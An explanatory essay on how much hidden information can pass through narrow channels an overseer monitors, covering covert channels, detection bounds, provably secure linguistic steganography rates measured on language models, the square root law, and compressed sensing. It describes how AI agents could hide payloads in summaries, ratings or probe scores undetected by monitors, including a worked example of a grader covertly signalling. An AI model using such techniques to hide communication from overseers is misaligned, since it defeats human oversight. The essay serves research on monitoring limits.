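# How much hidden information can pass through narrow channels that an overseer monitors

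## What a narrow monitored channel is and how hidden information is counted

A narrow monitored channel is a restricted communication path that someone watches, such as a form with a few boxes, a score out of ten, or a short note that a supervisor reads before the recipient does. A sender can hide information only in the choices that the restrictions leave open. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, provides a way to calculate how much they can hide. Researchers now study this problem in AI systems, but it is much older than those systems.

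Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program owned by someone else. The customer wants the program's result without the owner learning anything. But the owner must get a copy of the bill, and the program can encode customer data in the amount. If the bill is stated to the cent, its last two digits have a hundred possible values, so a program that can choose them freely can send any one of a hundred messages. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating the leak requires what Lampson called masking, in which the customer calculates the bill from published prices and the service can only accept or refuse it, as with a purchase order.

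Besides using the bill, a program can leak data by varying how heavily it loads the machine, because another program running at the same time can observe the slowdown. The signal is noisy, but with a suitable code the program can send data reliably through any nonzero effect, however small. To block this, the operating system might have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk accesses. Where that wastes too many resources, Lampson suggests tolerating some leakage and limiting its rate.

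Lampson used "covert" only for channels that were not meant to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine, and called the bill a "legitimate" channel. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) restates the problem for AI agents and counts the bill as covert too. In this wider sense, a covert channel is any feature of permitted output that carries information nobody meant it to carry. This usage suits language models better because nearly all their output appears legitimate.

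About a decade after Lampson, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells can write to each other only through trustees who work for the warden. The warden allows the letters on condition that he can read everything in them and that it looks innocuous. To coordinate an escape, the prisoners have to hide their plan inside innocent-looking letters. Steganography is hiding a message so that nobody notices it is there. The innocent letter is called the cover, and the escape plan is the payload. In the AI case, the warden corresponds to an overseer, the person or organisation responsible for checking the channel, and the trustees correspond to a monitor, the mechanism that does the checking.

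Three channels of this kind are common in AI systems. The first is the summary an agent hands to the next agent after finishing a piece of work. The second is a score, either a number a model gives to grade an answer or the output of a probe (a small classifier that reads some property from a model's internal activations). The third is a message an agent picks from a fixed list, such as "approve", "reject" or "escalate". *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) observes that current AI systems communicate and store their memories in text, and that developers are starting to use simple probes in production.

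### Bits, entropy and capacity

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treats a message, for engineering purposes, as one selection from a set of possible messages, regardless of its meaning. A choice between two equally likely alternatives is one bit, and each doubling of the number of equally likely alternatives adds another bit.

When the alternatives are not equally likely, the measure is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome X:

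H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Four outcomes with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ have 1.75 bits, a little less than the 2 bits of four equal outcomes, because an observer can guess better. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once somebody has seen Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

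If X is the confidential data and Y is the message, I(X;Y) is the average number of bits that the message reveals about the data. Cover and Thomas's textbook *Elements of Information Theory* gives an example in which X has 1.75 bits of entropy and seeing Y leaves 1.375, so Y carries 0.375 bits about X. The quantity is symmetric, so X reveals as much about Y as Y does about X. Because it is an average, it can be low even if a rare message reveals all the data.

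Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the channel. Capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case for the sender, over every possible distribution of inputs:

C = max I(X;Y), over all choices of p(x)

Shannon's simplest example is a teletype with 32 symbols that can be sent in any order. Each symbol carries five bits, so a line that can send n symbols per second has a capacity of 5n bits per second, though it may never run at that rate. An overseer can therefore treat capacity as an upper limit on how fast information could leak, but not as evidence that anyone is leaking it.

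### The ceiling of log₂ K bits

If the receiver can see only K different outputs, one message carries at most log₂ K bits about anything. This is the most useful bound on a narrow channel and the easiest to get.

The proof in *Elements of Information Theory* goes through relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

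The relative entropy of Y's distribution with respect to q is never negative. If q gives each of the K outputs probability 1/K, the relative entropy equals log₂ K − H(Y). H(Y) is therefore at most log₂ K, and equals it only when all K outputs are equally likely. Mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y|X), and H(Y|X) is never negative, so mutual information is at most H(Y). A run of n messages therefore carries at most n log₂ K bits.

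The ceiling doesn't depend on the sender's skill, code or intentions, which makes it unusually solid by the standards of AI safety. Its usefulness varies greatly between channels. A choice among three fixed messages carries at most 1.58 bits. A summary of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has a ceiling of about 1,560 bits, or 195 bytes. That figure is correct but nearly useless, because almost all of the sequences it counts are gibberish that any reader would stop.

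The weak point is K, which has to count every output the receiver can tell apart. The permitted list may include only some of them. If the agent choosing among three messages can also choose among four distinguishable delays, the receiver sees twelve outputs and the ceiling rises from 1.58 bits to 3.58. Lampson doubted that there is any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so K may be undercounted and log₂ K too low.

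Messages often pass through several hands, and here a second theorem helps. Suppose that data X shape a message Y, and that somebody turns Y into Z without any further access to X. The data-processing inequality then guarantees that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

so no later processing can add information about the source. The proof expands the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

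The last term is zero because Z tells us nothing more about X once Y is known. Since I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). By the same reasoning, I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(Y;Z), so a chain can carry no more information than its narrowest step allows. For example, if an agent's summary reaches the next agent only as a rating from 1 to 10, nothing the next agent computes from that rating can recover more about the original data than the rating could hold.

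The theorem does not apply when the model rewriting a summary has also read the confidential file, because the model is then not processing Y alone. It can add facts about X that the original summary lacked.

### What a rating from 1 to 10 can carry

A model that grades essays from 1 to 10 has ten possible outputs, so each rating can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits. Shannon gives nearly the same figure, about 3⅓ bits, for a desk calculator's digit wheel, whose ten positions store one decimal digit. This is the channel's total capacity, and a sender reaches it only by using all ten ratings equally often.

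Suppose honest graders give only ratings from 6 to 9, with 6 and 9 each appearing one time in eight and 7 and 8 each appearing three times in eight. This distribution has an entropy of 1.81 bits, so a sender who must reproduce those frequencies can send at most 1.81 bits per rating. A single rating of 2 would expose the sender.

A sender could try to pass slightly more information by using the four ratings equally often, which raises the limit to 2 bits per rating. The relative entropy between these rating frequencies and the honest grader's is 0.21 bits per rating. After a hundred ratings, a monitor that knows both distributions will typically have about 21 bits of evidence that the grader is not the honest one, or odds of nearly two million to one. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies the same tradeoff to groups of AI agents. The divergence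 between innocent and coordinated behaviour determines how detectable the coordination is, and agents can reduce it only by passing less information.

Checking only how often each rating appears is a weak test, though, because each rating must also fit its essay. Suppose an overseer who reads each essay can narrow the honest rating to two neighbouring values, equally defensible. The essay then determines 0.81 of the rating's 1.81 bits, and the sender can choose the remaining 1 bit freely. A sender who hides more than that starts giving ratings that the essays do not support. So 1.81 bits per rating can pass unnoticed if the monitor sees only the ratings, but only 1 bit if it also sees the essays. That second figure would fall to zero if a marking scheme fixed every rating exactly.

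How much hidden information a receiver can read also depends on what else the receiver knows, even though the monitor sees the same rating either way. Suppose the sender signals by choosing the higher or the lower of the two defensible ratings. A receiver who has the essay and judges it the same way reads one bit. A receiver without the essay who sees a 7 cannot tell whether it was the higher of 6 and 7 or the lower of 7 and 8. Under this convention, the rating gives that receiver only 0.31 bits on average.

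Hidden capacity is the most payload that a channel can reliably carry under a stated monitor. The essay example shows why the monitor has to be specified. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) adopts a principle from older work on secure operating systems, that a claim about a covert channel is a claim about capacity and should be stated as a number. The paper puts a monitor on everything an AI agent sends out, then attacks it with adversarial encoders to measure the residual capacity, which is how much still gets through with the defence in place. This measurement is a lower bound, since a better encoder might get more through. The true figure lies between it and the upper bound of log₂ K, and the gap between the two bounds can be wide.

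### Passive and active monitors, with and without a shared key

A passive monitor reads the messages that pass and may raise an alarm. An active monitor can also change, delay or reject them. Simmons's warden was active. He let the prisoners write because he hoped one of them would accept a forged or altered letter as genuine, so the prisoners insisted on being able to authenticate the letters they received.

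An active monitor can lower the capacity without detecting anything. In the essay example, suppose the overseer picks half of the ratings at random and replaces each with a random choice between the two defensible values. A quarter of the hidden bits are then flipped, and the receiver does not know which. The capacity falls from 1 bit to 1 − H(¼, ¾), or about 0.19 bits, per rating. If the overseer redraws every rating, the capacity falls to zero. This doesn't make the grades worse, but only because the example assumes that both values are equally good. With real text, the overseer has to decide which differences in wording affect the meaning. Canonical forms, which allow one fixed wording for each permitted meaning, face the same difficulty.

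Active overseers can also pose as one of the parties to see whether the other replies through a hidden channel. Schroeder de Witt points out that this stops working once agents can authenticate each other, as Simmons's prisoners wanted to.

A sender and receiver who share a key, meaning secret information that the monitor lacks, can hide the statistical connection between the payload and the message. Suppose the payload is one bit and the key is one random bit. The sender transmits the payload unchanged if the key is 0 and flips it if the key is 1. To anyone without the key, the transmitted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the payload, so the mutual information between payload and message is zero, but given the key it is one bit. An overseer who compares confidential data with outgoing messages and finds no statistical connection has therefore not shown that no information is passing.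 The log₂ K ceiling still holds, because a key cannot increase the number of outputs the receiver can tell apart.

Agents without a secret key may still be able to hide information, because shared training or general knowledge may let them settle on conventions that an outside observer cannot predict or reproduce. Schroeder de Witt, drawing on earlier work in cryptography, argues that sufficiently capable agents can build channels that a passive monitor with limited computing power cannot in practice detect. This argument relies on strong assumptions about what the agents share, but it doesn't require a secret key if the channel has enough entropy. A long summary probably has enough, while a rating with one free bit has very little. Schroeder de Witt also warns that a small leak can cause serious harm.

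### Why the question has come back

Overseeing AI agents now depends heavily on reading what they write. Typically, one frontier agent reviews the actions and written reasoning of another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI has found in its pre-deployment tests that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. If agents can hide content in the text under review, the reviewer may miss it.

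That worry motivates UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda for proving what monitoring can and cannot achieve. The agenda is part of the Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI launched in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund had grown to £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants, in fields from mathematics to economics.

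AISI's agenda lists several open questions about hidden messages. The first is what theoretical limits there are on hiding information in natural language, the channel where log₂ K is least useful. Others are whether anyone can prove bounds for existing defences such as paraphrasing, and how an overseer could turn weak signs of steganography into firm evidence when many alarms are false. The agenda also describes it as unclear whether a language model could learn cryptographically strong steganography, or whether training would push it to, because this usually needs much deeper computation than the model performs internally.

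## How much a short text can hide without looking unusual

For free text, a tighter limit than log₂ K must account for how likely each text is. A sender who wants to avoid notice must produce each text about as often as an honest writer would, which limits the payload far more than vocabulary size does.

### Cachin's limit on detection

The standard definition of secure steganography comes from Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998), who treats the monitor's task as a hypothesis test. The monitor sees a text and must decide whether it came from P_C, the distribution of innocent covers, or from P_S, the distribution that the sender's hiding method produces. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two, which many papers call the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A method is ε-secure if

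D(P_C‖P_S) ≤ ε

This limits every possible detector, however much computing power it has. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on an innocent text with probability α and misses an altered text with probability β. Its verdict depends only on the text, and processing a text cannot increase the divergence between two distributions, just as it cannot increase mutual information. The divergence between the verdicts is therefore also at most ε:

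α log₂ [α/(1−β)] + (1−α) log₂ [(1−α)/β] ≤ ε

If a detector never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the inequality reduces to β ≥ 2^(−ε). When ε is 0.01 bits, such a detector misses at least 99.3% of altered texts. At the same ε, a detector that falsely flags 5% of innocent texts catches at most about 8% of altered ones, which is little better than flagging 5% of all texts at random.

Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, use a simpler but looser bound, Pinsker's inequality. In terms of the two error rates, it gives

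α + β ≥ 1 − √(½ ln 2 · D)

A detector that ignores the text has error rates that add up to 1, so looking at the text can lower that sum by at most the square root. The essay grader uses the ratings 6 to 9 equally often, while honest graders favour 7 and 8. In Cachin's order, the divergence between these distributions is 0.19 bits per rating (the earlier figure of 0.21 bits uses the reverse order). By Pinsker's inequality, the error rates for a single rating add up to at least 0.74. The best detector flags every 6 and every 9 and gets 0.75, so the bound is nearly exact here. But divergences add up over independent ratings, and after 16 of them the inequality no longer guarantees that the detector will make any errors.

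For long sequences, Cachin also proposed a weaker criterion that requires only the divergence per symbol to shrink towards zero. Wang and Moulin object in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the total divergence can still grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the text. In that case the monitor's probability of error eventually falls to zero. The total divergence over everything the monitor will see is therefore the measure that matters to an overseer.

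### Perfect security and the entropy ceiling

A hiding method is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero, meaning that the sent texts have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones. No test of the text can then beat guessing. But perfect security also limits the payload. If M is the payload and S the sent text, a receiver who holds the key learns

I(M;S|key) ≤ H(S|key) ≤ H(S) = H(C)

The last step holds because S and the cover C have the same distribution. So a perfectly secure text can carry, on average, no more payload than the entropy of the cover.

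*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that senders can get close to this ceiling for any source in which each symbol depends on at most k earlier ones. As the text gets longer, the hidden bits per symbol approach the source's entropy. The sender needs to know nothing about the source except k.

### Couplings

A coupling is a joint distribution of two random variables that leaves each one's own distribution fixed. Suppose the two variables are the payload, which is one fair bit, and the wording, where an honest writer uses a common wording three times in four and a rare one otherwise. If the sender picks the wording independently of the bit, the receiver learns nothing about the bit from the wording. The sender could instead use the rare wording half the time when the bit is 1 and never when it is 0. The monitor sees the same three-to-one mixture in both cases, but in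 the second the wording carries 0.31 bits about the payload.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2023) that a method is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense if and only if it corresponds to a coupling. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates this theorem together with a companion result, that the most efficient of these methods are those whose coupling has the lowest possible joint entropy. The reason is visible in the formula for mutual information:

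I(M;S) = H(M) + H(S) − H(M,S)

Perfect security fixes H(S) and the payload fixes H(M), so the sender can get more information through only by lowering the joint entropy H(M,S). In the wording example, the joint entropy is 1.81 bits if M and S are independent and 1.5 bits at its minimum, so at most 0.31 bits get through.

The choice of wording has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and even the best coupling of a single bit with a single choice leaves more than half of that ceiling unused. Spreading a long payload over many choices wastes less capacity but requires large couplings. Finding the best coupling is NP-hard, as *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) notes, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. According to *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), the best practical algorithm guarantees a joint entropy within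 1 bit of the minimum. For a token with less than 1 bit of entropy, that guarantee does not ensure that any of the payload gets through.

An overseer should not take comfort from this difficulty, because newer methods get close to the entropy ceiling without solving the coupling problem.

### When the sender can only edit

Sometimes the sender does not write the cover but edits something that already exists, such as a document by another author. Wang and Moulin calculated the hidden capacity for this case, assuming that the sender and receiver share a key and that the symbols of the cover are independent draws from one known distribution. Against a passive monitor, it is

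capacity = max H(S|C)

per symbol. The maximum runs over all ways of editing that stay within a set limit on changes and leave the distribution as it was. H(S|C) is the uncertainty about the edited text that remains for someone who has the original, so it measures how much choice the permitted edits leave. If the cover is a series of fair coin flips and the sender may change one in ten, the capacity is 0.47 bits per flip. If there is no limit on changes, the original plays no part and the capacity rises to the full entropy of the cover.

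Wang and Moulin also cover active monitors. If the monitor reverses a random 5% of the coin flips, a sender who can change only one flip in ten has its capacity reduced from 0.47 bits to 0.22. A sender with no such limit has a capacity of 1 − H(q, 1−q), where q is the fraction of flips the monitor reverses. When q is one quarter, this gives the 0.19 bits per rating in the earlier essay example.

The shared key makes the distribution of the edited text match the cover's exactly, but it doesn't raise any of these limits. In Wang and Moulin's general construction, the key is a secret random reordering of the symbols, which takes about 272 bits for 60 symbols. Some cases need a shorter key, and for fair coin flips under a passive monitor the sender needs no key.

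### Why predictable text hides little

The symbols of real text are not independent, so Wang and Moulin's formula does not apply to it directly. Language models get around this problem. Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The entropy of the whole text is the sum of the entropies at each step:

H(X₁,…,Xₙ) = H(X₁) + H(X₂|X₁) + … + H(Xₙ|X₁,…,Xₙ₋₁)

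The amount of information a text can hide therefore depends on the entropy of each next token. For example, a choice between a word with probability 99% and another with probability 1% can carry only 0.08 bits. Yan and Murawaki describe a point where "coli" is almost certain to come next. If a sender often wrote something else there, a detector could find the pattern.

This predictability is now the main obstacle to designing hiding methods. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, note that modern models write more fluently than older ones but concentrate their probability on fewer tokens, which leaves less room for a hidden message. Every method they tested hid less in text from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B than in text from Qwen2.5-7B, which they attribute to the DeepSeek model's lower entropy.

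The relevant entropy also depends on what the monitor knows, as it did with the essays. A monitor who has the prompt and the source document can compare a summary with what the model would write about that document. Without the document, the monitor cannot tell whether a summary looks unusual because of the facts the sender chose or because the document itself is unusual, so the sender can also hide information in what the summary reports.

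### Rates measured in 2026

Two papers from 2026 show how close a sender can get to the ceiling. Yan and Murawaki adapted range coding, a data-compression technique, and tested it on three older models, which continued web text from its first ten words while carrying a random 128-bit payload. Pang and Bai, in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, tested a different method on three newer models of about 7 billion parameters, which answered users' instructions in up to 800 tokens. Both teams generated 1,000 texts per model and sampled from the model's full vocabulary at its standard randomness setting.

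| Model | Entropy (bits per token) | Payload (bits per token) | Share of entropy used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 100.0% | Yan and Murawaki |
| OPT-1.3b | 4.67 | 4.70 | 100.7% | Yan and Murawaki |
| Llama-2-7b | 3.52 | 3.57 | 101.4% | Yan and Murawaki |
| Qwen2 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 99.1% | Pang and Bai |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 98.4% | Pang and Bai |
| Llama3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 99.2% | Pang and Bai |

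The ceiling applies to averages, and Yan and Murawaki attribute the figures above 100% to the limited number of texts. They calculated the share by dividing the payload by the average entropy, while Pang and Bai divided it by the information content of the tokens the model produced.

Entropy per token varies almost ninefold across the table, but the share a sender can use hardly changes. Some of the variation probably comes from the task, since an answer to a specific instruction is more constrained than a continuation of random web text. An overseer should therefore measure entropy on the text that passes through the channel rather than borrow a figure from another setting.

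Earlier methods left more of the capacity unused. The seven that Pang and Bai ran for comparison used between 40% and 93% of the available information, and Yan and Murawaki found that a method based on minimum-entropy coupling used 70% to 72%. Range coding used 99.9% of GPT-2's entropy even for a 32-bit payload, which fits into five or six tokens, so short payloads give no protection. In Pang and Bai's tests, hiding data did not noticeably slow token generation compared with ordinary sampling. Estimates of how much a capable sender could hide should now use the full entropy.

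Both methods leave the model's probabilities unchanged at every step, but they rely on pseudorandom numbers that the sender and receiver generate from a short shared key. They are therefore secure only against monitors with limited computing power, since a monitor with unlimited power could in principle try every key. Only the key has to stay secret, so the monitor can know the model and the hiding method.

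Detection tests were consistent with the proofs. Yan and Murawaki trained detectors on thousands of texts from each model, and the detectors' accuracy ranged from 48% to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Three human judges did no better. Pang and Bai's trained detector also performed at about chance.

Results like these are weak evidence without a proof, though. Jiang and colleagues tested a method that roughly triples the payload of earlier ones, partly by compressing the secret message first. They acknowledge that they have not proved it secure, and it departs from the model's own probabilities. Even so, their three detectors reached only 49% to 57% accuracy. A stronger detector, especially one with access to the model's probabilities, might do much better.

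The rates in the table are the best case for a sender. Both methods replace the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities, and in an ordinary deployment the developer, not the model, controls that software. A monitor who can replay the sampling may be able to notice the replacement. The receiver also needs the same model and the same preceding text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists several unsolved practical problems: the same model can compute slightly different probabilities on different runs, the receiver may split the text into different tokens, and the sender's and receiver's prompts may stop matching. Jiang and colleagues avoided the token problem in their experiments by giving the receiver the tokens directly, which a sender of plain text could not do.

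### The square root law

The new methods add no divergence at any step, but some older ones add a little. For GPT-2, Yan and Murawaki measured an average of 0.042 bits per token for Meteor and 0.00016 for ADG. With these figures, Pinsker's inequality limits how reliably a monitor can detect the hidden message, but only up to about 70 tokens for Meteor and about 18,000 for ADG. Messages in longer texts could still go undetected.

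When every change a sender makes adds some divergence from ordinary covers (the files that carry hidden data), the square root law limits how much the sender can hide. Andrew Ker and colleagues showed for images that the payload should grow only with the square root of the cover's size, as *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) recounts. Similarly, a sender with an imperfect model who transmits n images must keep the total payload proportional to √n to avoid almost certain detection, according to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field.

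The square root comes from the way evidence accumulates. Suppose a sender alters a fraction γ of n symbols, and the altered symbols follow a slightly wrong distribution. For small γ, the divergence per symbol is about cγ², where c depends on how wrong the distribution is. Over the whole text it is ncγ². To keep this total at a fixed level ε, the sender must hold γ down to √(ε/(cn)), so the number of altered symbols is

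γn = √(εn/c)

A longer text has more places to hide something, but it also gives the monitor more evidence, so the sender can alter only a smaller fraction of it without being noticed.

Suppose the essay grader wrongly believes that honest graders use the ratings 6 to 9 equally often, and replaces some honest ratings with ones that follow this pattern. Here c is about 0.24. If the grader allows a total divergence of 0.1 bits, the error rates of any detector add up to at least 0.81. Within that limit, the grader can replace about 6 ratings out of 100, or about 13 out of 400.

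Under some versions of the law, the sender can hide slightly more. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) describes a payload that grows as √n log n. The sender can alter about √n symbols and, without noise, each alteration can carry about log n bits because its position can convey information as well as its value.

*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) says the square root law holds for any hiding method. That is too strong, because Wang and Moulin's capacity grows in proportion to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the square root results "with a pinch of salt" and attributes the conflict to disagreement over which hiding methods are realistic.

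How the payload grows with the length of the text depends on whether the sender can reproduce exactly the distribution that the monitor treats as normal. If the sender can, each further token adds capacity without giving the monitor any evidence, so the payload can grow linearly even if the monitor knows the normal distribution perfectly. If the sender's version is even slightly wrong wherever it hides something, the evidence accumulates and the square root law applies.

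Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so the square root law is the realistic case for hiding data in them. But if the overseer expects ordinary output from a language model, that model's own probabilities define what is normal, and a sender with access to them can match them exactly. Hidden capacity then grows linearly with the amount of text, and the overseer cannot rule out a hidden payload by auditing the distribution of messages.

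The square root law can still apply when a language model has to pass for a human writer or a different model, because its probabilities then only approximate what the monitor expects. It may also apply when a model hides information through its own choice of words, without controlling the sampling software. Such a model would have to shift its choices without changing their overall frequencies, and it might not manage that exactly.

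### A 60-token summary

Suppose an agent writes a 60-token summary with an average entropy of 1.5 bits per token, close to what Pang and Bai measured for Qwen2. It can hide at most 90 bits without looking unusual, enough for about eleven characters of plain text. The log₂ K ceiling, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, is about 937 bits, so taking token probabilities into account lowers the limit by a factor of about ten. At the 0.67 bits per token in the table for Llama3, the limit would be 40 bits.

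If the summary grows from 60 to 240 tokens with the same entropy per token, a sender who can copy the model's distribution exactly can hide up to 360 bits, four times as many as before and still 1.5 bits per token. A sender who copies it imperfectly can hide less, depending on how good the imitation is and how much risk the sender accepts. If that sender can hide 10 bits in 60 tokens, the limit only doubles to 20 bits for 240 tokens, or rises to about 27 if the extra logarithmic factor applies.

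The two laws also differ in what an overseer gains by examining messages together. Suppose the agent sends four 60-token summaries instead of one long one. The imperfect sender can hide 10 bits in each, or 40 in total, if the monitor judges each summary on its own, but only about 20 in total if the monitor pools the evidence from all four. Pooling doesn't help against a sender who copies the distribution exactly. The overseer can then reduce the 360 bits only by changing the channel, such as by requiring shorter or more predictable summaries.

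## How much a short list of numbers can hold: compressed sensing

Some monitored channels carry numbers instead of words. An agent may pass on a dozen probe scores, or one model may send another a list of its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. A hundred numbers usually cannot describe 10,000 separate facts, because they give only a hundred equations for 10,000 unknowns. But a hundred equations can be enough if all but a few of the unknowns are zero. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when this is possible.

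Suppose a sender has a vector x with n entries, of which at most k are active, meaning non-zero. The vector is sparse if k is much smaller than n. The sender transmits m numbers,

y = Ax

where A is a table of m × n weights that the receiver also has. Each transmitted number, or measurement, is a weighted sum of all n entries.

If only one entry is active, two measurements are enough to find its position and value. The sender transmits the sum of the entries and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position. If only entry 4,217 is active and its value is 3, the measurements are 3 and 12,651, and dividing 12,651 by 3 gives the position. The measurements must be precise, though, because the information is in their digits. An error of 1% in the larger number would shift the calculated position by about 42 places.

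### Recovering several active entries

In principle, a receiver could try every set of active entries and keep the smallest one that fits the measurements. According to *Deterministic Bounds for Restricted Isometry of Compressed Sensing Matrices* (2011), k + 1 exact random measurements are enough for this search. Eleven numbers would then identify ten active entries among 10,000. But there are about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten to try, and finding the smallest set that fits is NP-hard in general.

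The practical method looks for the vector z that fits the measurements and has the smallest ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A computer can find it efficiently. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove that if A consists of independent Gaussian random numbers, this method recovers x exactly, with high probability, once

m ≥ C k log(n/k)

for some constant C. A single draw of A then works for every k-sparse vector. *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing* (2011) puts the requirement at roughly 2k ln(n/k), which is about 138 measurements for 10 active entries among 10,000. *Compressed Sensing* (2010) gives a somewhat lower estimate, 2k ln(n/m), or about 94. It adds that 2k + 1 measurements, here 21, can suffice when no entry is negative.

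The method works because of what A does to differences between vectors. Two vectors with the same measurements differ by some v for which Av = 0. Let S be the set of active entries of x. Adding v to x can lower the sum of absolute values on S by at most ‖v_S‖₁, but it raises the sum on all the other entries, where x was zero, by ‖v_rest‖₁. So x is the only answer if every such non-zero v satisfies

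‖v_S‖₁ < ‖v_rest‖₁

for every set S of k entries. Mathematicians call this the null space property. It fails only if A sends to zero some vector that is concentrated on a few entries.

An older condition, the restricted isometry property, requires A to roughly preserve the length of sparse vectors:

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

Recovery succeeds if this holds with δ below ⅓ for all vectors with up to 2k active entries. The condition covers 2k entries because two k-sparse vectors can differ in that many places, and A has to keep them distinct. Bandeira and colleagues note that checking whether a given matrix has this property is NP-hard. A sender can use random weights, which very probably have the property, but an overseer has no efficient general way to test whether a particular set of weights lets sparse messages through.

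Bandeira and colleagues also ran the method on random vectors with 100 entries, 50 times for each combination of m and k. It went sharply from almost always failing to almost always succeeding as the number of measurements rose past a threshold. An overseer who shortens the list to just below that threshold would therefore make this decoder fail almost every time. A stronger decoder might still work, since exhaustive search needs far fewer measurements.

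When x is only approximately sparse and the receiver wants an answer about as good as the best k-sparse approximation, k + 1 measurements are no longer enough. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) proves that every method then needs on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. The argument encodes about k log(n/k) × log n bits in a vector so that any successful recovery method could read them back. Each measurement can be rounded to about log n bits without preventing recovery, so there must be at least about k log(n/k) measurements. The full proof recasts this as a communication problem between two parties to allow for methods that sometimes fail. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the bound is information-theoretic, so unlimited computing power does not help the receiver.

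### Counting the bits

An overseer can also count bits directly. If any 10 of 10,000 entries may be active, the choice conveys

log₂ C(10,000, 10) = log₂ (10,000 × 9,999 × … × 9,991 / 10!) ≈ 132.9 − 21.8 ≈ 111 bits

This is more than the 90 bits that the 60-token summary in the previous section could hide. The formula k log₂(n/k) gives nearly the same figure, 99.7 bits, and *Number of Measurements in Sparse Signal Recovery* (2009) uses a construction that explains why. It divides the entries into k groups of n/k, with exactly one active entry in each group. Each group carries log₂(n/k) bits, so ten groups of 1,000 carry 99.7 bits. Dropping the one-per-group restriction adds the other 11.

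If the active entries also have values, those carry information too. A free choice of sign for each entry adds 10 bits in this example, and a free choice among 16 levels adds 40. The 111 bits is a maximum, reached only when all sets of ten are equally likely. Real properties of a text tend to occur together, which lowers the entropy.

The number of measurements is a poor guide to the number of bits. Seven 16-bit numbers can take 2¹¹² combinations, enough for a sender to give every set of ten its own code number and send it in seven numbers instead of 138. Vompa (2026) observes in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that such codes are fragile, because a small error can turn one set into a completely different one. With weighted sums, a small error in the measurements produces only a small error in the result.

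### Superposition

Neural networks seem to store information in a similar way. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". A layer with a few thousand activations appears to represent far more features than that. In the usual explanation, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the network scales the direction of each active feature by its value and adds the results. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the network can tolerate this interference if only a few features are active at once. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

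There is some direct evidence that networks add features together. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's activations for a picture of both.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed superposition developing in very small networks. The researchers trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing the extra features depended on a ReLU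 at the output, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without one, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

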